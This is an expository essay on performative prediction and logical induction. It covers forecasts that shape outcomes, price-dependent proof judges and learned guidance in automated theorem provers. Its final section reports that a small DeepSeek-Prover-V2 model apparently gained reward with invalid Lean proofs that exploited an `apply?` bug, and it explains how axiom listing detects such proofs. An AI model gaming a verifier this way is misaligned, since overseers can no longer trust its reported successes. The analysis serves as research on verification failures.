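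When reactions vary from case to case, no predictor's accuracy can exceed the proportion of cases with a fixed point. Michael (2015) proves this in *Introspective Forecasting* for predictions that name a single outcome, such as "yes" or "no". If every answer would defeat itself in 30% of cases, the best possible predictor is right 70% of the time.

Defensive forecasting requires tests that vary continuously with the forecast. The outcome's reaction to the forecast can be discontinuous, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what it is. The forecaster solves for the price at which a gambler stops trading, which may be far from a forecast that comes true.

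### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that influence what they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) considers people drawn from a fixed population, each with features x, such as age and smoking history. A predictor announces a number p for each person, and the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way. For example, a forecast of heart disease may lead to treatment, but it cannot change how much the patient smoked in the past. The reaction may also change abruptly with p, as when school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a cut-off. Most earlier work in the field assumed smooth reactions.

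Perdomo counts a predictor as valid, up to an error ε, if the average of c(x, p)·(y − p) is between −ε and ε for every test c in some collection. With a single test that always equals 1, the average forecast only has to match the average outcome. With every bounded test, each forecast has to equal the true probability of the outcome given x and p. He calls the property *performative multicalibration*.

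He shows how to find such a predictor without knowing the reaction. The first stage runs a defensive forecasting algorithm for n rounds on people whose outcomes really do react, and keeps the prediction rule from every round. For each new person, the finished predictor picks one of these n rules at random and announces its forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

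R(n)/n + 4·√((log |C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where |C| is the number of tests and R(n) bounds the algorithm's total error over the n rounds. For a finite set of tests that are continuous in p, one of the algorithms of Vovk and colleagues makes the first term √(|C|/n). With ten tests, a million rounds and δ at 1%, the whole bound comes to about 0.014.

The theorem assumes that outcomes are bounded and that the reaction to forecasts stays the same. If people began to respond differently after the first stage, the finished predictor could fail. The error bound for the n rounds would still hold, since defensive forecasting allows Reality to change its behaviour at any time.

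Perdomo also proves that when outcomes are yes or no and the tests include a set of rival prediction rules, no rival has a noticeably lower squared error than the valid predictor on the data that resulted from the valid predictor's forecasts. He calls this *performative stability*. The comparison favors the valid predictor, because if a rival had made the forecasts, people would have reacted to those instead and the data would have been different.

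His example has no features, only a forecast p and an event. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No fixed forecast is exactly right. A predictor that alternates at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it passes every continuous test to within any desired error. Its squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast produces here. A predictor that always forecasts 0 has a squared error of 0.01, since the event then happens one time in a hundred. Always forecasting 1 gives the same error.

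Betting would make the forecasts worse. At any price from 0 to 50 cents, a buyer gains one cent per share on average, and above 50 cents a seller does. A market that corrects every bias its traders can profit from would therefore move away from the accurate prices at either end and settle in the middle, where its forecasts are least informative. The paradoxical sentences with a threshold of 80 cents showed the same conflict between accuracy and unexploitability, but there the exploitable market lost 21 cents per share in exchange for greater accuracy, while here it would lose only one.

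### Forecasting each reaction separately

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, change the question that the forecaster has to answer. Instead of giving one probability for an outcome Y, the forecaster gives a separate probability for each possible reaction A. They call the target *forecast-invariant* if, once A is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the distribution of Y:

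P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Here do(F) means that someone sets the forecast to F, as opposed to merely observing it.

One example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Policymakers can introduce social distancing (A = 1) or not (A = 0), and there will be many cases (Y = 1) only if they do not. If the forecaster gives a single probability of many cases, and policymakers introduce distancing whenever it is above one half, no forecast can be correct, because a forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many.

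Now suppose the forecaster gives two probabilities of many cases, one with distancing and one without, and policymakers choose the action with the lower probability. The forecaster announces 0 with distancing and 1 without it. Policymakers introduce distancing, there are few cases, and both forecasts are correct. They still react as strongly as before, but their reaction no longer changes what is being forecast, because distancing has the same effect whatever the forecaster said.

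This works only if every route from the forecast to the outcome goes through A. If many people stay at home when they read a bad forecast, whatever the government does, then the number of cases given the government's policy still depends on the forecast. Hidden common causes are also a problem. If policymakers act either on a high forecast or on private reports of a severe wave, then distancing after a low forecast is a sign that they had such reports, so the probability of many cases given distancing again depends on the forecast.

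Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists in every model that fits a causal diagram if and only if the diagram separates the forecast from the outcome once A is given. Without this separation, a particular model may still have a correct forecast, as the wheat example shows, but the diagram alone cannot guarantee one.

Even a well-posed conditional question can have an answer that nobody can check. In the Covid example, a forecaster could announce a 30% probability of many cases without distancing and 0% with it. Policymakers would still introduce distancing, so the false 30% would never be tested. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. The agent that always goes right because of a false belief about going left has the same problem. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules generally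 fail to elicit correct forecasts in these settings, which matters once forecasters can profit from shifting the outcome.

### Calibration without accuracy

Calibration over soft-edged ranges is the only property here that a forecaster can guarantee however outcomes react to the forecasts, provided that outcomes keep arriving. Accuracy depends on the reaction, as does the number of forecasts that remain correct once outcomes react to them. There are none against Oakes's opponent, there is one in the wheat farmers example, and there can be several with a self-fulfilling prophecy, all of them calibrated.

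How much this matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many of a set of events will happen, not which ones. If someone cares equally about each event, calibrated forecasts are enough to predict the total gain or loss. But choosing between two policies this way requires forecasts that are calibrated under each policy.

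In Perdomo's example, suppose the event is an accident that costs $1,000. A forecaster who stays near 50% for 1,000 days can expect about 500 accidents and budget correctly for $500,000. Always announcing 0 would have led to about ten accidents, costing $10,000 in total, even though the forecast was for none. The first forecaster's record is almost perfectly calibrated, but it does not show that about 490 of the 500 accidents were avoidable.

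## When prices decide what gets proven, or when

A mathematician with limited time might use the market's prices to choose what to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues list a similar problem as open. Their algorithm has no mechanism for directing its own reasoning, so nobody can tell it to concentrate on, say, Goldbach's conjecture. They speculate that a separate program could decide how to use its computing time by consulting a partly trained logical inductor about which other facts are likely to bear on the conjecture. If the program's proofs also settle the market's bets, then the process that settles the bets depends on the prices.

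Suppose the judge reports only theorems, and prices affect only which theorems it reports and when. Garrabrant and colleagues do not analyse such a judge. Arguments below without a named source are new derivations from their definitions and theorems.

### A judge that reads yesterday's prices

A logical inductor still exists if the judge reacts to prices with a delay of one day. The published algorithm uses the judge's reports in only one step, where it gives each simulated trader a budget. If a trader with a budget of b dollars has already lost b dollars in some plausible world, the algorithm cancels all the trader's later orders. Otherwise it shrinks the day's order until the trader's losses can't exceed b dollars in any plausible world. To determine which worlds are plausible on day n, it needs Dₙ, the set of everything reported by then. The next step finds prices at which the traders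 together gain almost nothing in any world, plausible or not, so it doesn't need the judge's reports.

If Dₙ depends only on prices up to day n − 1, a program can compute Dₙ each day from those prices, then set the budgets and find the prices for day n. The Dₙ are then a computable, growing sequence of finite sets, which is all the definition of a deductive process requires, so the proof that no efficient trader exploits the prices applies unchanged.

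A judge that reacts to prices on the same day is harder to accommodate. The budgets would depend on prices that the algorithm has not yet chosen, and a sharp rule such as "check it if its price is at least 10 cents" would make the budgets jump. The fixed-point argument might then fail, because it requires continuity.

### Changing only the order

One possible judge keeps a fixed list of all possible proofs in order of length. On odd days it checks the next proof on the list, and on even days it works on whichever open sentence has the highest price. It checks the kth proof on the list by day 2k − 1, whatever the prices are. It therefore reports every theorem eventually, which makes it complete for its theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their guarantees for any complete judge, regardless of the order or speed of its reports, so all the guarantees hold for this one.

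Without the fixed list, a rule for choosing which sentence to settle next can also determine which sentences are ever settled. Suppose the judge settles one sentence a day and always picks the open sentence with the highest price. If trivial theorems such as "57 = 57" keep arriving and the market learns to price them near a dollar, a theorem priced at 60 cents may never be settled.

The judge is still complete if it consults the list only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and follows the prices on all other days. This works because a judge only has to reach each theorem once. A schedule this sparse would not be enough for the exploring agent discussed earlier.

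Long delays make the market slower to correct its mistakes. Suppose that each day it prices a new theorem at 90 cents, and a trader can hold only one share at a time. The trader buys a share, waits for the judge to confirm the theorem, and earns 10 cents. If confirmation takes 10 days, the trader makes a dollar in 100 days. If the prices push these theorems to the back of the queue and confirmation takes 1,000 days, the same profit takes 10,000 days. The criterion rules out unlimited profit in both cases, but the second market can keep underpricing theorems for much longer.

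Logical induction sets no deadline for a theorem's price to approach a dollar, so such delays cannot violate one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of a dollar. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price that is still outside some margin after that margin's deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds. Otherwise, non-dogmatism keeps the sentence's limiting price below a dollar, so the search for a low price succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

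Order can also permanently affect the prices of sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Suppose no axiom or report mentions a sentence c, and a logical inductor's price for c tends to 30 cents. A second market prices each sentence by swapping c and "not c" in it and looking up the first market's price for the result. Its price for c tends to 70 cents. The second market is also a logical inductor over the same judge, because the swap turns plausible worlds into plausible worlds and efficient traders into efficient traders with the same profits.

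A third market can follow the first if the judge reports theorem α before theorem β, and the second otherwise. It differs from one of them on only finitely many days, so it is a logical inductor too. If the judge first reports whichever of α and β had the higher price on day 5, those two prices decide whether c settles at 30 cents or at 70, even though the prices of both theorems end up at a dollar.

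The published bounds on such limits are loose. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the theory does not refute a sentence, its limiting price is at least C·2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. If the theory does not prove the sentence, the limiting price is at least that far below a dollar. This minimum distance halves with each extra bit of κ.

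### A judge that ignores cheap sentences

Now suppose some questions may never get an answer. A slow program takes a whole number as input and always outputs an even number. Let φₙ be the sentence "the first n outputs are all even", for n = 4, 5, 6 and so on. Peano arithmetic proves each of these sentences, since running the program on the first n inputs amounts to a proof. From day n on, the judge checks the price of φₙ each day. If the price is 10 cents or more, the judge runs the program and reports the result. Otherwise, it does nothing. None of its other reports mention the program.

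A logical inductor over this judge can keep the price of every φₙ below 10 cents forever. We can construct one by starting with a judge that never reports on the program and taking any logical inductor over it.

1. There are 16 possible patterns of even and odd for the first four outputs. Their limiting prices add up to a dollar, so at least one pattern has a limiting price of 6.25 cents or less.
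2. If the cheap pattern is not "all four even", exchange "even" and "odd" for the inputs where it differs. As with c and "not c", the result is another logical inductor, and in this one φ₄ has a limiting price of at most 6.25 cents.
3. Every later φₙ implies φ₄, so its limiting price is no higher. A theorem on the persistence of knowledge then implies that, from some n on, the price of φₙ is below 10 cents on day n and every day after. Each of the earlier sentences can reach 10 cents on only finitely many days.
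4. Set the prices of these sentences to zero on those days. Changing finitely many days preserves the criterion.

The price of every φₙ is now below 10 cents whenever the judge looks, so the judge with the 10-cent rule never runs the program and makes the same reports as the silent judge in the construction. The market is a logical inductor relative to the reports it actually gets, even though it prices infinitely many theorems below 10 cents.

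A different market with the same judge learns the pattern. Suppose it never prices φₙ below 10 cents on day n. The judge then checks and confirms every φₙ, so the prices tend to a dollar and the floor soon has no effect. The self-fulfilling sentences also had two stable outcomes, but their prices determined whether they were true. Here every φₙ is a true sentence of arithmetic regardless of its price, which determines only whether the judge confirms it.

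Provability Induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' term for early belief in provable patterns, does not apply to the neglected sentences. Unless those sentences are reported as proven, the trader used to prove this result can never recover the money from its first purchase to buy again.

Another theorem, Uniform Non-Dogmatism, does apply. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, their limiting prices are all at least some constant ε > 0. True reports cannot refute any φₙ, so the limiting prices of the φₙ cannot fall towards zero as n grows. But in the example ε is at most 0.0625, which is below the judge's cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to one cent would not rule out the problem, because a list that starts with the first seven outputs has 128 patterns, and at least one of them has a limiting price below 0.8 cents.

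A cutoff that falls towards zero does ensure that the judge eventually reaches every theorem. Suppose the judge checks any sentence whose price on day n is at least 1/n dollars. If it never reported on some theorem, that theorem's limiting price would still be positive by non-dogmatism. The price would eventually exceed the cutoff, and the judge would check the theorem after all. It may take a very long time to reach theorems with low prices.

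The neglect also depends on the judge having a limited list of questions. Suppose the judge applied the 10-cent rule to every sentence in the language, and some undecidable sentence θ had a limiting price of 50 cents. Since φ₄ is a theorem, "φ₄ or θ" and "φ₄ or not θ" are theorems too. Each has a limiting price of at least 50 cents, so the judge checks and confirms both. Together they rule out every world in which φ₄ is false, so the judge has settled φ₄ without checking it directly. A judge that accepts only finished conjectures from a list, or that refuses to check such artificial combinations, can't settle φ₄ this way.

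### What true but selective reports guarantee

Let Γ be the theory the judge draws on, and let Δ be the set of everything it ever reports. The judge may be incomplete for Γ, but it is complete for Δ by definition. Δ is consistent if Γ is, because every report is a theorem of Γ. The guarantees proven for a general theory therefore hold with Δ in place of Γ, with "provable" now meaning "follows from the reports by the rules for the logical connectives". Results about programs and the market's own prices also require Δ to describe computations. If the judge neglects the records of the market's own calculations, even the theorem that the price of a paradoxical sentence approaches its threshold may no longer apply.

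Prices still converge, because the trade that forces them to do so never needs a report.

Selective checking changes coherence in the limit more. The limiting prices still form a probability distribution, but it covers the worlds consistent with Δ, including some that Γ rules out. In Garrabrant and colleagues' proof, a trader waits until the reports imply the relevant fact, but with selective checking they may never imply it. Suppose Γ proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, but the market prices "φ and ψ" at 95 cents. The sentence "not both φ and ψ" then costs about 5 cents, so a judge with a 10-cent cutoff may never check it. φ and ψ can each stay priced at 95 cents or more, although at most one of them is true.

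Non-dogmatism also holds, so the limiting price of an undecidable sentence stays below a dollar, which is reasonable caution. Unfortunately, the same is true of a neglected theorem, whose price should converge to a dollar.

The calibration theorem assumes that every sentence in the sequence is decidable, but the neglected ones are not decidable relative to Δ. All the φₙ in the example are true, yet their prices stay below 10 cents. Calibration can still hold above the cutoff. Suppose the judge settles the nth sentence on its list if and only if that sentence costs at least 10 cents on day n, and a bundle contains w shares of the sentence, where w is zero if the price is at most 10 cents and rises gradually to one just above that. If w is zero, the bundle is worth nothing. Otherwise the judge will settle the sentence, which determines the bundle's value. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version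 of the calibration result for such bundles. It implies, for example, that if the frequency of truth among sentences priced between 50 and 60 cents converges, its limit is between 50% and 60%.

Someone who tests the market against the judge's record would therefore find it well calibrated at every price the record covers, but the record doesn't include the market's errors at prices below 10 cents.

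A judge's choice of which sentences to settle may also depend on more than prices. For example, a proof search might confirm true sentences but never refute false ones. Suppose the judge confirms a fraction a of the sentences in some stream, refutes a fraction b, and never settles the rest. Suppose also that no efficient trader can tell in advance which sentences fall into which group, and that reports always come within a known time if they come at all. A buyer at price p must count unsettled shares as worthless in the worst plausible world, so the buyer's worst-case gain averages a − p per share. A seller must count them as worth a dollar each, for an average of p − (1 − b). Neither can profit in the worst case if p is between a and 1 − b.

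The table applies this to streams in which half the sentences are true.

| Confirmed | Refuted | Never settled | Prices at which neither trader profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | $0.50 only |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | $0.50 to $1.00 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | $0.30 to $0.80 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | $0.00 to $1.00 |

In the second row, a market that prices every sentence at 90 cents badly overprices the half that are false. A seller who notices this still cannot exploit the market, because no report ever rules out the worlds in which those sentences are true.

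Unbiasedness from feedback requires spacing that depends on how long a computer needs to work out each answer, not on when the judge reports it, so the guarantee still holds if the judge is slow but complete. It breaks if the judge never reports an answer, because the theorem also assumes that every answer is determined by the theory for which the judge is complete.

Suppose the program with even outputs is fast, and a trader runs it and knows that every φₙ is true. Buying each φₙ at 5 cents still does not exploit the market, because without reports the trader's worst plausible loss grows with every purchase. Letting traders submit proofs to the judge would change this, but by definition they can only buy and sell.

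### Conditioning on reports that prices selected

Closure under conditioning suggests another way to handle a selective judge: start with a logical inductor over a weak theory and condition its prices on each report as it arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that conditioning a logical inductor over the empty theory on the axioms of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. For an infinite list of sentences, however, their theorem requires a fast program that can write down the nth sentence in time for day n.

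Reports selected by price need not meet this requirement. Whether the judge reported φₙ depends on whether its price reached 10 cents, and calculating that price with the published algorithm can take far longer than a fast program is allowed.

A trader can see the prices without calculating them, but the size of its orders must vary continuously with those prices. A bet on φ conditional on ψ amounts to buying "φ and ψ" and selling some amount of ψ, so the trader has to know which sentence ψ is. If the choice of ψ depends on whether a price was 9.99 or 10 cents, the trader can't switch sharply from one sentence to the other at the cutoff.

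A program can avoid this problem by waiting. On day m, it spends m steps simulating the market and the judge, and conditions only on the reports the simulation has reached. The step limit ensures that the program can write down this list quickly, and every report eventually appears on it. The theorem then applies, so the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the weak theory with all the reports added, though they may not reflect a report until long after the judge has made it.

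### Automated provers that choose where to search

Automated theorem provers already use learned estimates to decide where to look for proofs. The theorems above do not apply directly to these estimates, because they are not prices in a logical inductor, but the estimates raise the same coverage problem. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each formal step, which keeps the reported proofs sound, but the estimates still influence which proofs the search finds.

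*Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover in which a single model both proposes the next step and estimates how promising each unfinished state of a proof is. The model learns these estimates from states that occur in successful proofs and from nearby states that the system disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. The states it failed to prove can include provable ones on which the search gave up too soon. If training lowers the estimates for states like these, later searches may spend less effort on them and again miss their proofs. The sentences priced below 10 cents stay unproven in the same way, although a prover that generalises from other successful proofs might correct its low estimates.

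*Compile to Compress* (2026) explicitly uses estimates to guide its search and search results to train the estimates. The prover repeatedly revises a draft proof and has to choose which draft to revise next. It starts with a random search and uses the results to train a first set of estimates. These guide the next search, and its results are used for another round of training. The selectivity has a real benefit, since the aim is to reach useful revisions that a random search would be unlikely to find.

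This prover chooses drafts at random using a softmax rule. In its basic form, the rule makes the probability of choosing a draft proportional to e raised to the draft's estimated value. Of two drafts with values 2 and 0, the prover would choose the first about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. A low estimate makes a draft less likely to be chosen but never rules it out. With a limited computing budget, though, the prover may in practice never choose a draft whose probability is small enough.

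*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) studies the less forgiving case of a prover that always takes the step with the highest estimated value. The paper derives a performance guarantee from the accuracy of the prover's estimates, but the guarantee requires coverage. The training data and the choices the prover later faces must lie within a common region, and that region must include at least one of the best next steps from each state on which the prover is evaluated. A theorem with a short proof may still fall outside the guarantee if its best first steps are of a kind missing from the training data.

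## When prices change what is reported as true

The judge with the 10-cent cutoff omitted many theorems but reported only theorems. If prices can influence the verdicts themselves, a judge may also report falsehoods. Garrabrant and colleagues' definition of a deductive process allows this because it does not require the reported sentences to be true. The arguments below are new derivations from their definitions and theorems, except where a source is named.

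### A judge that agrees with the market

Suppose a judge takes one sentence a day from a list and looks at its price from the day before. The judge reports the sentence if the price was at least 50 cents, and its negation otherwise. If that report would contradict earlier ones under the rules for the logical connectives, the judge reports the opposite instead, so it never contradicts itself. A program can check for such contradictions in any finite set of sentences by trying every assignment of true and false.

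A logical inductor over this judge exists because the judge reacts to prices with a delay of one day. Let Δ be the set of everything the judge ever reports. Δ is consistent and the judge is complete for it, so prices converge, the limiting prices form a probability distribution, and the market is calibrated. But the distribution is over the worlds in which every report is true, and the calibration theorem counts a sentence as true if it follows from the reports.

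The first ten decimal digits of π are 1415926535. Suppose the list contains the sentence "this digit is even" for each digit, and the market prices six of these sentences at 98 cents and the other four at 2 cents, for reasons unrelated to π.

| Decimal place | Digit | Price of "this digit is even" | Judge's report | Is the digit even? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.98 | Even | No |
| 2 | 4 | $0.02 | Not even | Yes |
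| 3 | 1 | $0.98 | Even | No |
| 4 | 5 | $0.98 | Even | No |
| 5 | 9 | $0.02 | Not even | No |
| 6 | 2 | $0.98 | Even | Yes |
| 7 | 6 | $0.02 | Not even | Yes |
| 8 | 5 | $0.98 | Even | No |
| 9 | 3 | $0.02 | Not even | No |
| 10 | 5 | $0.98 | Even | No |

The market is almost perfectly calibrated against the reports. The judge reported all six of the 98-cent sentences as true and none of the four 2-cent ones, so the prices were off by two percentage points. But according to the digits, one of the six 98-cent sentences is true (17%) and two of the four 2-cent sentences are true (50%). The average squared error is 0.0004 against the reports and about 0.67 against the digits. Pricing every sentence at 50 cents would have given an error of 0.25 by either measure.

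A trader who calculates the digits and bets one share on the right answer each time gains 2 cents on each of the three correct reports and loses 2 cents on each of the seven wrong ones, losing 8 cents overall. A trader who has worked out the judge's rule bets on whatever costs more than 50 cents and against the rest, and gains 20 cents.

Trades like the second one push prices towards 0 or a dollar. The argument about self-fulfilling sentences still works with "reported" in place of "true", as long as earlier reports don't settle the sentence. The prices can therefore accumulate only at 0, 50 cents and a dollar. As before, floors and ceilings on the prices can produce any pattern of verdicts that a fast program can compute.

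Coherence spreads the errors to other sentences. Suppose the judge reports that exactly four of the ten digits are odd, the second, fifth, seventh and ninth. Suppose it also correctly reports the theorem that if exactly these four digits are odd, the ten digits add up to an even number. The market must then come to price "the ten digits add up to an even number" near a dollar, even though the digits add up to 41.

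Non-dogmatism does not help, because it keeps a sentence's limiting price strictly between $0 and $1 only if the reports neither prove nor disprove that sentence. The price of "the second digit is even" still tends to $0, although the digit is 4. The theorems about the market's own prices may fail altogether, because they require the reports to describe computations correctly.

### When no plausible world is left

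The judge can maintain its false report about the second digit only if it never reports the arithmetic that refutes it. Suppose it publishes reports without checking them against earlier ones, and is otherwise complete for Peano arithmetic. Its other reports will eventually imply that the second digit is even, which contradicts the false report. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, any contradictory set of sentences has a finite contradictory subset, so the reports published by some day m are already contradictory.

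No assignment of true and false both respects the logical connectives and makes every report in Dₘ true, so PC(Dₘ) is empty. Because later days only add reports, PC(Dₙ) is also empty for every later n.

Whether a trader exploits the market depends on the set of its net worths on each day in every world plausible that day. Days without plausible worlds add no numbers to this set, so every number in it comes from the first m − 1 days. On each of those days, the trader holds some cash and shares of finitely many sentences. If there are k sentences, they can be true or false in at most 2ᵏ combinations, so the holding has at most 2ᵏ different values. The set is therefore finite (or empty, if m = 1) and has an upper bound, so the trader does not exploit the market.

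This argument works for any trader and any prices, so if a judge ever contradicts itself, every market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to it.

For example, the trader described earlier buys one share of "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents, and the judge reports the sentence on day 100. If the judge then reports the negation on day 200, the trader's profit is last assessed on day 199, at $99.50. The trader can keep buying forever, but no later profit counts. The market could also price "1+1=2" at zero, or alternate between zero and a dollar, and still be a logical inductor. All of the guarantees fail, including convergence.

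Garrabrant and colleagues' existence theorem applies to any deductive process, so it covers contradictory judges, but its guarantee has no value in that case. They exclude such judges at the start of the section on the properties of logical inductors, where they assume that the theory Γ is consistent.

Prices can cause the contradiction. Suppose a judge reports every sentence that cost at least 95 cents the day before. If the market prices both φ and "not φ" at a dollar on day 1, the judge reports both on day 2. A trader who sold one share of each on day 1 received 2 dollars and owes 1, but once the judge has reported both sentences, no trader's gains count. The market therefore satisfies the criterion whatever prices it quotes later.

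Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, set two conditions that would exclude such judges. They call a statement assured if a derivation of it is available in some formal system. The system must be consistent, since an inconsistent one derives everything. It must also be fixed before the statement is chosen, so that no one can pick a system to suit the statement. A judge that takes its verdicts from prices lets the market pick the system.

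The agreeable judge checks for contradictions before each report. This keeps the criterion meaningful, but whichever report comes first stands, even if it is false. If the judge had already reported that the second decimal digit of π is not even, it would have to reject the correct calculation showing that the digit is 4.

### A judge that withdraws its verdicts

A judge that discovers its mistake could instead take back the false report. A later set of reports would then lack a report that an earlier set contained, so the sets would not form a deductive process, and the theorem that a logical inductor exists would not apply.

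Early belief in provable patterns is the guarantee most obviously at risk. Its proof assumes that once the judge has confirmed a theorem the trader bought cheaply, the trader can count on the dollar it pays and buy again. After 100 purchases at 90 cents, all confirmed, the trader has spent 90 dollars and is 10 dollars ahead. If the judge then withdraws all 100 reports, worlds in which all the sentences are false can become plausible again, and in those worlds the trader has lost 90 dollars. If such withdrawals can happen after any number of purchases, the possible loss has no limit, and the strategy no longer counts as exploitation.

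Convergence looks safer, because the trader who buys low and sells high doesn't need any reports. But suppose the judge alternates forever between reporting φ for two days and replacing it with "not φ" for two days, and we apply the definition of exploitation to these reports as if they were a deductive process.

If a market prices φ near $1 while the judge reports φ and near $0 while the judge reports its negation, a trader can buy low and sell high, gaining almost a dollar from the market each cycle. The market therefore fails the logical induction criterion, even though its prices agree with the judge every day.

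A market that always charges 50 cents, whatever the judge reports, also fails. A trader can buy N shares on the first of the two days when the judge reports φ and sell them on the second. On the first day, φ is true in every plausible world, so the trader appears to be N/2 dollars ahead. On the second day, the trader gets the purchase price back. If N is 1 in the first cycle, 2 in the second and so on, the trader's assessed worth is never negative and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market despite never making any money.

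The buy-low, sell-high argument is convincing for an ordinary judge because the existence theorem guarantees that some market can't be exploited by any such trades, and the argument shows that this market's prices converge. With the alternating judge, both obvious candidates fail. A less obvious market might pass, but no theorem guarantees it, so the argument gives no reason to expect a reasonable market to converge.

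Buying at 10 cents and selling at 90 no longer works if each new verdict closes all open bets on φ, paying a dollar a share if the verdict is φ and nothing if it is "not φ". Suppose the price is 10 cents before each verdict of "not φ" and 90 cents before each verdict of φ. Shares bought at 10 cents expire worthless before the price rises, and a trader who sells at 90 cents must pay out a dollar after the verdict. Traders are now betting on the next verdict about φ rather than on φ itself. They can still gain 10 cents a share by buying at 90 cents just before a verdict of φ, or by selling at 10 cents just before a verdict of "not φ". But those trades push the price towards a dollar before one verdict and towards zero before the other, which widens the swings instead of ending them.

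One remedy is to have the judge report what its verdict was on each day. The sentence "on day 12 the verdict was φ" stays true after the judge changes its verdict. A log of such sentences only grows, so it is a proper deductive process, and a logical inductor over it exists. In the alternating example, the market would learn to predict the verdict for a given day well in advance. But the log does not determine whether φ is true. Connecting the log to φ would require an additional rule about when a verdict is good evidence.

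### Sentences that no proof will settle

Withdrawing verdicts also has an advantage, because some true sentences have no proof. If a program halts, a finite record of its run proves that it does. As Kang and Kim explain, a program that runs forever leaves no such evidence, and Turing's undecidability theorem implies that no method can certify every non-halting program. So some programs run forever even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they do.

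If a market pays a dollar for a sentence only when someone proves it, then for one of these programs, "this program halts" and "this program never halts" are both worth nothing, even though the second is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that such a market predicts provability rather than truth. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares according to what they would pay in each plausible world. Every plausible world makes exactly one of the two sentences true, so their limiting prices add up to a dollar.

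The prices might settle at 70 cents for "never halts" and 30 cents for "halts". The 70 cents is a degree of belief, not the probability of a proof, which is zero. No reported theorem will ever confirm or correct that belief. Non-dogmatism keeps the price below a dollar even though "never halts" is true.

Now suppose the two prices were the other way round when the judge looked, and the judge reported "this program halts" because the market favoured it. The judge is otherwise complete for Peano arithmetic. The report is false, but Peano arithmetic cannot refute it, so the axioms and the report together form a consistent theory. Every guarantee holds for that theory, including those about the market's own prices. Seeing the program still running after a billion steps does not rule out that it halts later.

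Because an undecidable sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, a false verdict on it does not make the theory inconsistent, and no proof in the theory can show that the verdict is false. The false verdict about a digit of π, by contrast, could survive only if the judge suppressed ordinary arithmetic. Otherwise, the criterion no longer worked.

A judge that may revise its reports can do better here. It starts by reporting "this program never halts" and withdraws the report if the program halts. Its verdict on each program is eventually correct, although nobody can tell in general when this has happened.

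This method does not extend to all of mathematics. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider computable rules that give every sentence a value each day and may revise it any number of times. They prove that if the sentences include those with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", no such rule has values tending to 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. Such a rule would amount to a definition of truth simpler than the sentences it covers, which a theorem of Tarski's rules out.

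### Invalid proofs that a checker accepted

Proof checkers are meant to report only theorems. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks finished proofs, and the rest of the software helps users write proofs and passes them to the kernel. In 2025, Lean accepted several proofs that its kernel had never checked.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained language models to write Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The large model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The small model, with about one hundredth as many parameters, solved 13 that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues called this unexpected and described it as a skill the small model had discovered in training. The small model often used certain lemmas about the sizes of sets that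 the large model did not use, and the paper printed two examples.

Both printed proofs are invalid because each contains the command `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a lemma that might fit. According to *LeanTree* (2025), leaving this command in a finished proof has the same effect as writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. One of the proofs is supposed to show that a block of ones in a certain kind of n × n table has at most n entries, but it uses `apply?` at the step that should establish the inequality.

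Lean normally warns about placeholders, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains why it didn't do so here. `apply?` inserted the placeholder without recording an error. A second problem, which arose from the lemmas about sizes, then made Lean stop before it issued the warning or handed the theorem to the kernel. Because Lean showed no errors, the testing software counted the proof as a success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The bug affected versions of Lean before 4.20.0, and Ren and colleagues had used 4.9.0.

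The report that Lean had verified a proof was false, but the theorems are probably true, since they come from a competition that asked students to prove them or find the answer.

Anyone who knew what `apply?` does could spot the gap in the printed proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a check that doesn't require reading them, which is to have Lean list the axioms a compiled proof depends on. One proof by the small DeepSeek model, for a 1997 Putnam problem, looked like an ordinary induction, compiled, and passed a scan for the word "sorry". But its list of axioms included the one Lean uses to fill in missing steps.

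*LeanTree* suggests that the small model may have beaten the large one on some problems because it had learned to exploit `apply?`. The evidence is indirect, but the reward would have encouraged this, since it depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof. Lean's verdicts did not depend on the model's estimates. A judge's reports can therefore be false even when they don't depend on prices, if a search for accepted proofs is likely to find the judge's flaws.

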